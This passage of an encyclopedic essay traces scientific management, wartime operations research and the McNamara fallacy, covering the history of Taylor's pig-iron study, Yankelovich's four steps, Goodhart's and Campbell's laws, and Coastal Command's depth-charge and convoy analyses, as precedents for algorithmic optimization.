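# Scientific management, operations research and the McNamara fallacy as precedents for algorithmic optimization

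## What is being compared, and what is the McNamara fallacy?

Scientific management, operations research and systems analysis are three ways of running an organization by measurement and calculation. Engineers, scientists and economists developed them between the 1880s and the 1960s and applied them to steelworks, submarine hunting, bomber fleets and, by the 1970s, city fire brigades. The McNamara fallacy, which critics associate with all three, is the mistake of deciding by what is easily measured and treating the rest as unimportant or nonexistent. It is named after Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company who was US Secretary of Defense from January 1961 to February 1968, through most of the American build-up in Vietnam. Writers on technology now cite these methods and the fallacy as precedents for algorithmic optimization, in which software draws up shift rotas, ranks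 job applicants or learns by trial and error to raise a score.

### Three methods and the people who carried them

Scientific management, or Taylorism, began in American machine shops. Frederick Taylor started timing jobs at the Midvale Steel works in Philadelphia in the early 1880s. Over the next two decades he used the timings to build a system that broke work down, fixed one method and a daily task for it, and tied the worker's pay to the task. In 1910 a group of engineers and the lawyer Louis Brandeis chose the name "scientific management" for use in a dispute over railway rates, and Taylor published *The Principles of Scientific Management* the following year. By then he was also lecturing at Harvard Business School, which had opened in 1908.

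Operations research, which the British call operational research, uses data and mathematical models to advise on how to use existing people and equipment. It began in Britain in 1937 and 1938, when scientists working on radar found that the sets were of little use until somebody worked out how fighter controllers should act on the readings. American forces had their own groups by 1942. The founders were mostly physicists, biologists and mathematicians, and few had any connection with Taylor's engineers. They shared Taylor's habit of watching an activity, counting, and rearranging it. But they counted the results of operations rather than one man's daily output, and the commanders they advised were free to ignore them.

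Systems analysis grew out of operations research after 1945, mainly at RAND, a research organization that the Army Air Forces set up under a contract with Douglas Aircraft and that became an independent non-profit in 1948. RAND's analysts compared whole future systems or policies by their cost and modelled effectiveness. A bomber that nobody has built has no record of sorties, so they had to assume much of what wartime operations researchers could look up. Economists became prominent in the work, and in 1961 several of them moved to McNamara's Pentagon. Alain Enthoven, for example, earned a doctorate at MIT in 1956, spent four years at RAND on contract research for the Air Force, and then took a post advising McNamara, according to American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*. Later in the 1960s, others took the same methods to civilian agencies and to New York's city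 government.

McNamara had a different background. He took his MBA at Harvard, taught there, served in the Army Air Forces from 1943, and was one of ten veterans of that service who became Ford executives in 1946. Welcome to the Jungle's *Ever heard of the "McNamara Fallacy"?* (2020) calls the group by its usual nickname, the Whiz Kids. Enthoven and his Pentagon colleagues got the same nickname fifteen years later, so the two groups are easy to confuse. The men at Ford had a background in managing by figures, and the men from RAND had one in comparing weapons by models. Both approaches came together under McNamara at the Pentagon, but only the first has even a loose connection to Taylor, through the business school.

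### Objective, proxy and optimization

An *objective* is what an organization wants to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the objective. *Optimization* is the search for the available option that makes a chosen quantity as large or as small as possible.

Take an emergency department with a single doctor. The objective is that patients recover. Recovery is slow to show itself and depends on much besides the doctor, so the managers judge the department by a proxy, the average wait before the doctor sees a patient. Suppose that four patients arrive in an average hour. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and consultations of varying length, the average wait in hours is

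a / (s × (s − a))

where a is the number of patients arriving per hour and s is the number the doctor could see in an hour of steady work. With consultations that average twelve minutes, s is 5 and the wait is 48 minutes. Cut them to ten minutes and the wait drops to 20. At eight minutes it is about 9, and at six minutes it is 4.

The first cut is probably good for patients. Each loses two minutes with the doctor but spends 28 fewer minutes waiting in a corridor, where some would have got worse or gone home. The last cut saves five minutes of waiting but removes a quarter of the consultation. At some point, further cuts improve the proxy but no longer serve the objective, and a manager can't identify that point from waiting times alone. That would take other data, such as how many patients return within a week with an illness the doctor missed. Without such data, a manager trying to minimize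 waiting times would have reason to keep shortening consultations until doctors spent no time with patients.

So a proxy can be a sound guide over the range in which people first tried it but a bad one beyond that range, and optimization pushes an organization beyond it.

### Yankelovich's four steps

Daniel Yankelovich (1924–2017), an American social scientist and opinion researcher, gave the McNamara fallacy its name and described it as a slide in four steps, with a verdict on each:

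1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is "okay as far as it goes."
2. Disregard what is hard to measure, or assign it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading."
3. Presume that what is hard to measure is not very important. "This is blindness."
4. Conclude that what is hard to measure does not exist. "This is suicide."

In the emergency department, the managers would first log the waits. They would then leave missed diagnoses out of the monthly report, or count each one as thirty minutes of waiting because they needed a figure for the spreadsheet. After a year or two, nobody would ask about diagnosis at all. The invented figure deserves more suspicion than the omission because, once it is in the spreadsheet, it looks like a measurement and enters the calculations as one.

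Yankelovich also gave a plain definition, which Jono quotes at length in *The McNamara Fallacy*. A person facing a complex problem full of intangibles measures only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the others are difficult to measure or because he assumes that they cannot matter much or do not exist. These failings differ because someone who leaves a thing out because he cannot measure it still knows that he has left it out and can go back to it, whereas by the third step he no longer knows.

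The historian David Hackett Fischer had already described the general idea in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), where he called it the "quantitative fallacy". Many writers use that name and "McNamara fallacy" interchangeably.

### From a marketing speech to Vietnam

People who quote the four steps usually cite *Corporate Priorities*, a 1972 business study. A typical example is the blog Secret Agency (2017), which credits the steps to that title and dates them to 1972, "in the aftermath of the Vietnam war." The war was still being fought in 1972; the last American combat troops left Vietnam in 1973 and Saigon fell in 1975.

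The steps appeared before 1972. Stimpunks' *McNamara Fallacy* and Kris Yotam's wiki's *McNamara fallacy* both cite them to "Interpreting the New Life Styles", an article by Yankelovich in the 15 November 1971 issue of the trade magazine *Sales Management*. Yankelovich had already set out the steps a month earlier in "The New Odds", a speech at a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. The speech is dated 15 October 1971. A library catalogue at the University of Rochester gives that date some support, because it lists *The Meaning of Marketing* by Zornow (1971), an address by the president of Kodak to the same club on the same day.

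The wording fits this order. In the speech, each step comes with a verdict. The magazine text keeps only the last verdict, "suicide". It also omits the charge about arbitrary numbers, since its second step is merely to disregard whatever one cannot easily measure or give a value. The passage that people cite to 1972 follows the speech almost word for word. The magazine probably shortened the speech and *Corporate Priorities* went back to the full version, but this is an inference from the wording alone.

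Yankelovich mostly had cars in mind. He had done research for Ford while McNamara worked there, and by Jono's account the findings covered both demographic figures and the meanings people attached to small cars. When Ford assessed the work, it kept the figures and threw out the meanings, which were more significant. A reply to readers on Sketchplanations, the site that carries Jono's piece, states explicitly that the name came from this experience and not from the war. Kris Yotam's wiki limits the reference to the two months when McNamara was Ford's president, which seems too narrow, since he had been an executive there since 1946.

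Yankelovich used Ford as his example in the speech, but his target was wider. He spoke of a method "justly celebrated in business and in government" and of a fallacy that threatened many aspects of American life, including marketing. In 1971, mentioning McNamara and government together would have brought the Pentagon to mind. Yankelovich also praised McNamara as brilliant and dedicated.

No single text seems to have attached the label to Vietnam. David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) fixed the public picture of McNamara as a Defense Secretary who trusted only statistics, and the body count, the US military's tally of enemy dead, became the standard illustration. *Corporate Priorities* came out the same year. Anyone who later met the four steps under that date, with McNamara's name on them and no mention of small cars, would naturally take them for a verdict on the war. Kelleher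 (2021), in *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits the management writer Charles Handy with later popularizing the phrase in *The Empty Raincoat*. Kelleher dates that book to 1984, but it came out in 1994, and Beddowes (1994) reviewed it for *The Independent* that February in *The dilemma of not being where we hoped*. Doctors have since applied the label to cancer trials whose main result is the time before a tumour grows, when patients want a longer or better life.

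McNamara's reputation made the transfer easy. *Leadership lessons untold*, a history of his later years at the World Bank, describes how critics ridiculed him for claiming that ["every quantitative measure we have"](*Leadership lessons untold*) pointed towards victory.

McNamara's own stated position was more careful. In a commencement address, quoted from the *Harvard Business Review* in the Law Department Management Blog's *Robert McNamara quote that pertains to benchmarks, their limitations and contributions*, he granted that some phenomena "transcend precise measurement" but argued that this excused nobody from analysing what could be measured. He was defending the first step while rejecting the fourth, at least in principle. Whether his departments rejected it in practice has to be judged case by case from the evidence.

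### Two laws about measures under pressure

Writers often mention the fallacy alongside two laws that describe different problems. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Both date from the 1970s. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats them as independent discoveries, of which Campbell's came first, and argues that some forms of the problem are unavoidable because of the nature of metrics. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later, broader paraphrase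 by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

The McNamara fallacy means ignoring what nobody has measured, while the laws describe what happens to a measure once people have a reason to move it. Either can occur without the other. An emergency department might record its waiting times honestly and reward no one for them, but still commit the fallacy by never looking at missed diagnoses. Another might track diagnoses closely but promise bonuses for short waits, leading staff to post someone at the door to greet each arrival and stop the clock. Its managers haven't ignored anything, but their recorded waiting times are now worthless as a measure of how long patients wait for care.

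The remedies therefore differ. To avoid the McNamara fallacy, an organization needs to look at more things, including those it can describe but not measure. That does little against Campbell's law if each new measure also determines somebody's pay. The two problems make each other worse, because managers who have come to look only at the proxy cannot tell when it stops being reliable.

### Four questions for every case

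Since "they relied too much on numbers" fits almost any failure after the fact, the cases from Taylor's steelworks to present-day software need the same, more specific questions:

- **Who chose the measure?** A foreman, a scientist, a minister and a software supplier want different things from a number, and the people whose work it describes have seldom had a say.
- **Did anyone check it against the objective?** In the emergency department this means following up patients after they leave. A check of this kind is the most direct protection against the fallacy, and it has to go on after the first success, because a proxy that works at ten minutes may fail at six.
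- **Could the people being measured distort it?** This depends on who records the figure and on what they stand to gain or lose by it. A submarine does not fill in the form that records its own sinking. An officer reporting enemy dead does.
- **Who could overrule it?** Someone may have the formal power to set the number aside and still lack the time, the information or the standing to use it.

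## What did Taylor's scientific management measure, and did it work?

Taylor timed each motion of a job and used the times to calculate how much a good worker ought to do in a day. He thought employers did not know this amount and that workers had sound reasons for keeping it from them.

### Why workers held back

In *Shop Management*, which began as a 1903 paper, Taylor (1911) called deliberately working slowly "soldiering". He attributed some of it to natural laziness but the larger part to how employers set pay. Most employers had a figure in mind for what a labourer or machinist ought to earn in a day. When a man on piecework sped up and earned more, his employer lowered the price per piece. After two or three cuts he was working much harder for his old wage, and everyone around him had seen it happen. Older workers taught younger ones to go slowly and pressured anyone who set a record.

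Milder pay schemes had a similar weakness. Under the premium plan of Henry Towne and Frederick Halsey, a firm took the quickest recorded time for a job as the standard and gave a worker about a third of the wages he saved by beating it. Taylor imagined two men, Smart and Honest, who each earn 20 cents an hour and are each given a new job that could be done in one hour. Smart first takes four hours and Honest takes an hour and a half. When both later finish in one hour, Smart earns 40 cents for the job and Honest about 23, because Smart's slower first time gave him an easier standard to beat.

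Rate cutting therefore deprived employers of information they needed. Taylor timed the job himself instead of relying on workers for this information, and promised that the rate would then stay fixed.

### From the stopwatch to the daily task

The observer started with a first-class man working fast and timed each part of the job separately. For loading pig iron, rough bars from a blast furnace, the parts were picking up the bar, walking with it on the level, walking with it up a plank, dropping it, and walking back empty-handed. The observer timed the lifting and dropping in hundredths of a minute and the walking per foot, and averaged the important parts over several men. A manager with a stock of these unit times could also set a rate for a job that nobody had yet done. The historian Daniel Nelson recounts in *A Mental Revolution* (1992) that Taylor hired Sanford Thompson in 1895 to work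 out standard times for various occupations, and that the two planned to publish the times and sell them to employers.

Next came an allowance for rest and unavoidable delays, which Taylor admitted was the hardest part to decide. Suppose that the motions take t minutes per piece, that the working day has D minutes, and that the allowance is a fraction r of the day. The daily task is then

D × (1 − r) / t

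If a job takes two minutes and the working day is ten hours, an allowance of 20 per cent of the day gives a daily task of 240 pieces, and an allowance of 40 per cent gives 180. A stopwatch can measure how long the job takes, but not how large the allowance should be. Taylor defined a first-class man's pace as one he could keep up for years without injury to his health, and a few days of timing could not show whether he could.

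Under Taylor's *differential piece rate*, a worker who completed the task earned a high price per piece, and one who fell short earned a low price. Taylor first applied it in 1884, at Midvale, to a standard steel forging. Machinists had been turning four or five a day for 50 cents each. After timing the elements of the job, Taylor concluded that a man could turn ten if he and his lathe both ran at full speed all day. The new price was 35 cents each for a man who turned ten and 25 cents each for anyone who turned fewer.

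| Forgings in a day | Pay at the old rate | Pay at the differential rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| 9 | $4.50 | $2.25 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $3.50 |

Finishing the tenth forging therefore added $1.25 to the worker's pay. The firm also saved money. It put the cost of running the lathe at $3.37 a day at either speed, so by Taylor's figures the full cost of a forging fell from $1.17 to 69 cents. About two-thirds of that saving came from spreading the machine's cost over twice as many pieces, which allowed the wage to rise while the cost per forging fell.

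During the wage reductions of 1893, somebody mistakenly replaced the differential rate on this job with a flat 25 cents a forging, and output dropped to between six and eight a day. Taylor took this as the best possible demonstration of the differential's value. But the mistake also cut a man's pay for ten forgings by a dollar, so the machinists may have been responding to the lower pay. Taylor also conceded that better management of small details in the shop had contributed to the original gain.

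The last step moved planning from the workers to an office. Clerks there decided the order of jobs, wrote cards specifying the tools, method and time for each, and recorded the results. Taylor wanted as much of the brain work as possible done in this office, and he wanted to divide the old foreman's job among eight specialists, a system called functional foremanship. Under task management, he wrote, "the control of the speed problem rests entirely with the management." At Bethlehem, each labourer got a slip of paper every morning with his tonnage and earnings from the day before. Warehouse software now keeps a similar count, but updates it continuously.

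### The pig-iron study as Taylor told it

Taylor's favourite example came from the yard of the Bethlehem Iron Company in Pennsylvania, where he was a consultant from 1898 to 1901. According to his *Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911), the Spanish-American War raised the price of pig iron, and the company sold 80,000 tons that had been lying in a field. A gang of about 75 men carried the bars, each weighing about 92 pounds, up a plank and into railway cars. Each man loaded about 12½ tons a day, but Taylor's team calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48.

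Taylor's team watched the gang for three or four days, picked four men, looked into their histories and habits, and chose one. Taylor called him Schmidt and described him as a small, energetic and slow-witted Pennsylvania Dutchman who was very careful with money. Schmidt agreed to lift, walk and rest exactly when a man with a watch told him to, for $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. By half past five he had loaded 47½ tons of pig iron, and *The Principles of Scientific Management* claims that he "practically never failed" to do so over the next three years. His output rose nearly fourfold and his pay rose by 61 per cent.

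Many readers doubted that anyone could load so much. Taylor replied with what he called a law of heavy labour, which his mathematician Carl Barth had derived from earlier experiments. According to this law, a first-class man handling 92-pound bars could carry a load for only 43 per cent of the day, or 58 per cent if the bars weighed half as much. Schmidt's 47½ long tons amounted to 1,156 bars. Carrying them an average of 36 feet each, at the walking speed Taylor gave, would have taken about 250 minutes, or 42 per cent of a ten-hour day, and meant walking nearly eight miles under load.

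If Schmidt walked back at the same speed, the return trips took another 250 minutes, which left only about 100 minutes for picking up bars, waiting and resting.

### The same study in the records

In 1974 Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni published "Taylor's Pig Tale", based on a June 1899 report they had found among Taylor's papers. The report was by James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, the two assistants who had carried out the pig-iron experiment. Harada's Japanese article *テイラーの「銑鉄運搬作業実験」について* (1977) follows their findings almost day by day.

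The stock was about 10,000 tons, and the price of iron began to rise only after the war had ended. Taylor's starting figure was sound, since the company's records for early March 1899 give an average of 12.8 tons a man. On 11 March, before anyone had changed the men's pay, Gillespie and Wolle watched twelve men picked at random load 23.8 tons each, nearly double the official average.

On 13 March Taylor's assistants took ten of the best men from a gang made up mostly of big Hungarians and told them to load as fast as they could. The ten moved 16 tons in 14 minutes and were exhausted. From two days of observation, the assistants concluded that a first-class man could load 75 tons in ten hours if he could keep up his top speed. They subtracted 40 per cent for rest and delays and set the daily task at 45 tons.

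The trial doesn't yield 75 tons a man. As Harada points out, ten men loading sixteen tons in 14 minutes is 68.6 tons each over ten hours, and taking 40 per cent off that leaves 41. The 40 per cent allowance has no derivation. Taking 30 per cent off 75 tons would have made the task 52½ tons, and taking 50 per cent off would have made it 37½. The 14-minute sprint gave no reason to prefer any of these allowances. Taylor then fixed the price at 3¾ cents a ton, so a man had to load more than 49 tons to earn $1.85.

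The scientific selection of Schmidt did not happen either. Gillespie and Wolle told ten men from the Hungarian gang to start piecework on 16 March. The men refused, and the company dismissed them the next day. After a delay of nine working days, a foreman elsewhere in the works talked seven of his own men into volunteering. Five turned up on 30 March, loaded about 32 tons each and earned $1.19, four cents more than the ordinary day wage. Three came back the next day, and by the afternoon only Henry Noll, the man Taylor called Schmidt, was still loading. Noll weighed about 135 pounds and had put 45¾ tons into a car by himself.

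Noll also fell short of the daily task of 47½ tons on six of the eleven days he worked in the first half of June 1899. He loaded between 30.7 and 68.3 tons a day and averaged 45.9. Another labourer, Simon Conrad, averaged 55.1.

Wrege and Hodgetts (2000), in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, re-examined the primary sources and judged the anecdote erroneous. An editor's note in American Heritage's *Vell, Den, I Vas A High-priced Man* calls the story "mainly fiction". That is fair to the dialogue and the selection but less so to the tonnage, since Noll did load about three and a half times the old average. Some of the embellishment came from Taylor's associate Morris Cooke, who assembled the book's text in 1907 from Taylor's papers and talks. *Letter to the Editor* compares Cooke's treatment of the pig-iron story to a reporter livening up a dull one.

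The plainer account in *Shop Management* leaves out Schmidt and the war, and mentions that opponents of piecework persuaded or intimidated new recruits into leaving. It also includes an admission more important than any of the invented details, which is that Taylor had made the Bethlehem tasks so severe that at most one labourer in five could keep up. He wrote that anyone who could not average $1.85 was replaced by someone who could. By his figures, the yard's pieceworkers handled 3.56 times as much per day as the day workers over the year to April 1900. That ratio compares selected men with ordinary ones, so it is weak evidence of how much better the method was. Taylor maintained that the men who left found other work within a day or two because labour was scarce.

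Tons loaded was a good measure of output at Bethlehem, and anyone could check it by looking into the railway car. Taylor had no comparable measure of a reasonable day's work, so he estimated one and later presented the estimate as a law. The statistician W. Edwards Deming would attack such numbers as quotas.

### Watertown, Congress and Hoxie

The army began introducing Taylor's methods at the Watertown Arsenal, its gun-carriage factory in Massachusetts, in 1909. In August 1911 a moulder in the foundry refused to be timed with a stopwatch and lost his job, and the other moulders walked out for about a week. They complained that the timing was humiliating and un-American. Nelson, who dates the strike to 1912, says they walked out because the army might use time study to cut pay rates.

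A special committee of the House of Representatives took evidence from October 1911 to February 1912. Taylor testified in January that scientific management did not exist without "a complete mental revolution" among workers and managers alike, and that time study, pay systems and other devices were not scientific management in themselves. Under that definition, no failure could count against it, because a strike would show only that the mental revolution had not happened. The committee thought it was too early to judge the new systems and recommended no legislation. The unions kept campaigning, and in 1915 Congress barred the use of army and navy appropriations for stopwatch studies or bonus payments. It renewed the ban for more than thirty years.

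Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, led the most thorough inspection of the period, for the US Commission on Industrial Relations. Early in 1915 he visited about 35 workplaces with one adviser from the management side and one from the unions. In *Scientific Management and Labor*, published that year, he reported that practice varied enormously and that few shops matched Taylor's description. Many of the people who timed the work had little training. They used their own judgement to decide which man to time, how fast he ought to go and how much to allow for fatigue. Hoxie accepted that the methods could raise output but denied that they set fair tasks or fair wages scientifically. If he was right, tasks and wages were still open to bargaining, which Taylor had hoped to eliminate.

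Managers outside Taylor's circle gave workers stronger grounds for suspicion. In early 1913 the Firestone tyre company asked an employee named Robert Holmes, who had no experience of time study, to find out why its tyre workers earned so much. According to Nelson, Holmes timed the men for a day and concluded that the piece rates were too high. The managers cut the rates and the workers struck. Taylor had offered time study as a cure for rate cutting, but Firestone's managers used it as an excuse to cut rates.

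### What firms adopted

Between 1901 and 1915 Taylor's associates installed his system in nearly 200 American businesses, most of them factories. Nelson (1995), in *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940*, finds that in a third of those factories the consultants' work caused so much controversy that they never began time and motion studies. At least half the employees must have been onlookers. The consultants spent most of their time on machines, tools, production schedules, cost records and routing materials through the plant. At the Franklin Automobile Company they did almost nothing but scheduling and routing. Very few firms replaced their foremen with Taylor's specialists. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, had already concluded that practice bore "only a superficial resemblance" to the system Taylor and his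 disciples described.

This evidence is the best case for scientific management. Nelson attributes the improvements overwhelmingly to fewer delays and bottlenecks, better communication and wage incentives. The high-speed steel that Taylor developed at Bethlehem also improved the performance of cutting tools. The management writer Peter Drucker, quoted in American Heritage, thought that scientific management might be America's most powerful and lasting contribution to Western thought since the *Federalist Papers*. Taylor called the study of unit times by far the most important element of the system, but Nelson's evidence suggests that firms gained more from getting materials to workers promptly than from timing their work.

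The gains were not guaranteed either. Du Pont, the explosives and chemicals company, set up an Efficiency Division in 1911 after its general manager read Taylor's book. The division could not show large savings. The company closed it in 1914, after a trial of functional supervision in the dynamite-mixing department apparently caused several serious accidents.

Workers also went on restricting output to protect their wages or jobs, and Stanley Mathewson found the practice widespread when he surveyed American plants in 1928. Workers at General Motors and Westinghouse, which were known for advanced management, had the same attitude as workers in smaller and less modern plants. By then 56 per cent of the largest companies used incentive pay. Many of the consultants who installed it had dropped the rest of Taylor's programme, and Charles Bedaux, one of the most successful, made his career by getting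 workers to do more for less. Workers had little reason to trust a promise that the rate would stand, because Taylor's system had no way to stop the next manager from breaking it.

### Braverman's charge

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that the main harm of scientific management was to take knowledge of the work away from workers. In his account, managers first collected the craftsmen's knowledge, then reserved planning for themselves and used their monopoly on that knowledge to dictate each step. A machinist whose method is written on a card is easier to replace and has less bargaining power, even if his pay has gone up.

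Taylor's writing supports this reading. As a foreman at Midvale, he thought his workmen's combined knowledge and skill was ten times his own, and in *Principles* he described "gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" that workmen had possessed as part of a manager's job. In *Shop Management*, he wanted trained labourers to replace mechanics in almost any repetitive job, however much dexterity it needed. They would earn more than a labourer's wage but less than a mechanic's.

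Nelson replies that Braverman and other modern critics extrapolated from the book without looking at the factories. He concludes that scientific management did not change how much skill production required, and that first-line supervisors lost much of their authority. He thinks the deskilling argument has distracted attention from the more serious charges that employers used the system to speed up work, cut rates and get rid of average workers.

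Nelson has the better evidence on skill for the plants he studied, but evidence from those plants cannot settle a claim about what happened to work over the next half-century. His findings on control partly support Braverman. He reports that individual workers exercised less discretion, especially where managers used time studies to schedule production or set piece rates, and that the most skilled employees lost some of the managerial functions they had performed in practice.

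## When did operations research improve decisions in the Second World War?

The scientists who advised British commanders judged a change by its effect on an operation, such as how many submarines an air attack sank or how many merchant ships reached port. They succeeded most clearly at RAF Coastal Command, which flew patrols against German submarines (U-boats), and failed most clearly at Bomber Command, which attacked German cities by night.

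*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) gives a very small example. Soldiers at a field kitchen queued to clean their mess kits in two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. An analyst noticed that washing took three times as long as rinsing, so the rinsing tubs were idle most of the time. With three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, the kitchen could handle 50 per cent more men, and on most days the queue disappeared.

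### Depth charges

The physicist Patrick Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941 and started its operational research section that June. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the section never had more than about 25 members. Lancaster University lists physicists, mathematicians, communications experts, physiologists and biologists among them. One of the physicists, E. J. Williams, studied why aircraft sank so few of the U-boats they attacked.

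The main weapon was a 250-pound depth charge, which exploded under water and could sink a U-boat only within about 15 to 20 feet. Crews dropped several in a line, called a stick. In the first two years of the war they usually used a one-second delay or set the charges to go off at 100 to 150 feet. According to McCue's *Blackett's War*, a review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, that depth was an estimate of how far down a U-boat could get in the 50 seconds that passed, on average, between its disappearance and the attack. U-boat lookouts often saw the aircraft coming, which gave the boat time to dive.

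Williams analysed the attacks up to August 1941. Only about 1 per cent had definitely sunk the U-boat, another 2½ per cent probably had, and 15 per cent had caused some damage. But in about 40 per cent of attacks the boat was still visible, or had been out of sight for less than fifteen seconds. A charge with a lethal radius of 20 feet that explodes at 100 feet can sink a boat between 80 and 120 feet down, but not one on the surface. The deep setting suited boats that had dived earlier, but those had also moved sideways in an unknown direction, so the crew had to guess where to drop. Williams estimated that a boat at or just below the surface was about ten times as good a target.

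The old, deep setting matched the average U-boat, which crews could hardly ever hit. Suppose that a deep-set charge has a chance p of sinking a boat that dived early, and a shallow-set charge has a chance 10p of sinking one near the surface. In 100 attacks, 60 on boats that dived early and 40 on boats near the surface, the deep setting sinks 60 × p boats and the shallow setting sinks 40 × 10p, nearly seven times as many. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that each setting is useless against the other group and that Williams's tenfold estimate is exact.

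An RAF paper had already made the same point in December 1939, and the Air Staff at Coastal Command knew that surfaced boats mattered most. Williams added the counts and pressed for a change. The change came slowly, because Coastal Command had no pistol (the device that fires the charge) that worked at 25 feet until July 1942. The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* is therefore wrong to describe an immediate improvement in sinkings. Morse and Kimball credit the new setting with doubling the results "with no substantial change in the equipment", which doesn't fit the British case either.

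In April 1942 Coastal Command also began to receive charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, and the historian Baxter credits these with finally giving its aircraft an effective weapon. The section estimated that the chance of a kill grew with the cube of the lethal radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius would raise that chance by about 75 per cent. The analysts had argued for a better explosive, but other people invented, made and allocated it.

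Results were still disappointing at the end of 1942. The Air Staff wanted a bigger bomb and the section wanted more small ones, but photographs of attacks showed that aim was the more urgent problem. Crews believed that their error along the line of flight was about 20 yards, but it was 50 or 60. They had been trained to aim ahead of a moving U-boat and were aiming too far ahead, so the middle of the stick of charges fell on average some 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Using the measured errors, the section recommended spacing the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, which it expected to raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. Coastal Command accepted the recommendation in March 1943.

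About 2 to 3% of attacks on visible U-boats sank them in 1941, compared with about 40% in 1944, roughly a sixteenfold improvement. If the new depth setting doubled the kills and the wider spacing worked as predicted, together they account for a factor of about 2.7. That leaves a factor of about six for better aiming, Torpex, training and equipment, and the section contributed to some of these too. German orders in the summer of 1943 for U-boats to stay on the surface and fight also contributed to the improvement.

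### Convoy size

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, which the Royal Navy preferred to keep small. Blackett, who had moved to the Admiralty in January 1942, was studying how well escorts protected convoys when he noticed that the number of ships lost per convoy hardly depended on its size. Morse and Kimball point out that the similar losses per attack in large and small convoys could easily be misread as showing that size made no difference. The navy wanted as many ships as possible to arrive, so the right measure was the share of ships lost, which was lower in large convoys.

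If a convoy of N ships loses k ships on average, the share lost is k/N. If k stays the same as convoys grow, doubling the size of every convoy halves total losses, because the same number of ships sails in half as many convoys.

Geometry helps to explain why a large convoy did not lose more ships. If the ships keep a fixed distance apart, the area they fill grows in proportion to N, but the perimeter grows only with the square root of N. Escorts guard the perimeter. Take 1,200 ships, and suppose that each convoy loses one ship on average whatever its size:

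| Ships per convoy | Convoys needed | Perimeter of each convoy | Perimeter of all convoys | Ships lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 5% |
| 40 | 30 | 1.41 | 42 | 30 | 2.5% |
| 80 | 15 | 2 | 30 | 15 | 1.25% |

Perimeters are given as multiples of a 20-ship convoy's perimeter. Grouping the same ships into convoys of 80 instead of 20 halves the total perimeter to guard, so the same escorts can sail twice as close together.

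McCue notes that another analyst supplied this explanation only after Blackett had the statistical result. The explanation mattered because past records could not show what would happen to convoys larger than any they covered, while the geometry gave a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Before recommending the change, Blackett also asked himself which size of convoy he would want his own children to sail in.

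The arithmetic assumes that k stays the same as convoys grow. A convoy of 80 might be easier to find or attract more U-boats, although k would have to quadruple before it lost as large a share as a convoy of 20. There were also practical objections, and Morse and Kimball say that the analysts needed to know how ships behaved in port and in convoy before they could rule out harmful side effects. The navy eventually adopted much larger convoys. *Safety in Numbers*, an article on convoy probabilities, describes convoys of over 60 merchant ships in which escorts made up less than 12 per cent of the total, and the Naval Submarine League mentions one of 186 ships in 1944.

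Losses fell dramatically after the navy took Blackett's advice, according to McCue, but nobody can say how many ships the larger convoys saved. The Germans withdrew their U-boats from the North Atlantic in May 1943, after a rapid increase in air cover and a smaller increase in naval escorts. Air cover alone had a large effect. Coastal Command's analysts compared days on which U-boat packs of similar size attacked convoys with and without air cover. The convoys lost 75 ships in 43 days without aircraft, or 1.7 a day, and 24 ships in 38 days with them, or 0.6 a day. This comparison may overstate the effect of the aircraft, because the days without them probably included more days far from land or in bad weather.

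### Cecil Gordon and flying hours

In 1942 Coastal Command also asked its analysts how to get more flying out of its aircraft. Cecil Gordon, a biologist, supervised the work. A squadron's serviceability, the share of its aircraft that are fit to fly, can be a misleading measure of how well its mechanics are doing, because it can be high when the squadron flies too little. Suppose the mechanics could keep up with 900 flying hours a month, but the squadron flies only 450. The mechanics are idle half the time, and nearly every aircraft is ready. If the squadron flies the full 900 hours, its serviceability falls because some aircraft are always waiting for repair.

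The section's November 1942 report concluded that a squadron needed the right level of serviceability, not necessarily a high one. It also criticized allotting mechanics by the number of aircraft in a squadron, because their workload depended on the hours flown.

Gordon tested this on No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers. The squadron flew patrols whenever the weather allowed and added one sortie per day fit for flying until an aircraft was always waiting for mechanics. One observer recorded the state of every aircraft each half-hour, and the analysts also tracked the men's work to see whether any one trade was delaying the others. In three of the five months, the squadron beat its own previous best for flying hours per aircraft by 61 per cent. It also beat the best average any squadron had achieved over a single period by 79 per cent.

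HistoryNet says the method doubled the hours each aircraft could fly, but the trial found a smaller gain. The evidence for crediting analysis is still stronger here than for any of the other gains. The squadron kept its aircraft and maintenance organization more or less unchanged, so new equipment can't explain the difference. However, the Air Ministry's history mentions no second squadron flying on the old plan at the same time for comparison, and the men of 502 Squadron knew they were being watched, which may have affected the results.

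J. J. Vincent, who had worked with Gordon, later led a similar section at Transport Command. Observers there noted every half-hour what each airman in a maintenance gang was doing, a method close to Taylor's. They found that a man on duty did seven and a half hours' work at his trade in a day. Taylor would have made that a daily task with a price attached, but Vincent's section used it to work out how many men a base needed, after allowing for leave, days off and sickness.

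Flying hours were themselves a proxy, because Coastal Command's objective was to protect ships. Williams had worked out how hours related to sightings:

sightings = hours flown × speed × width searched × density of surfaced U-boats

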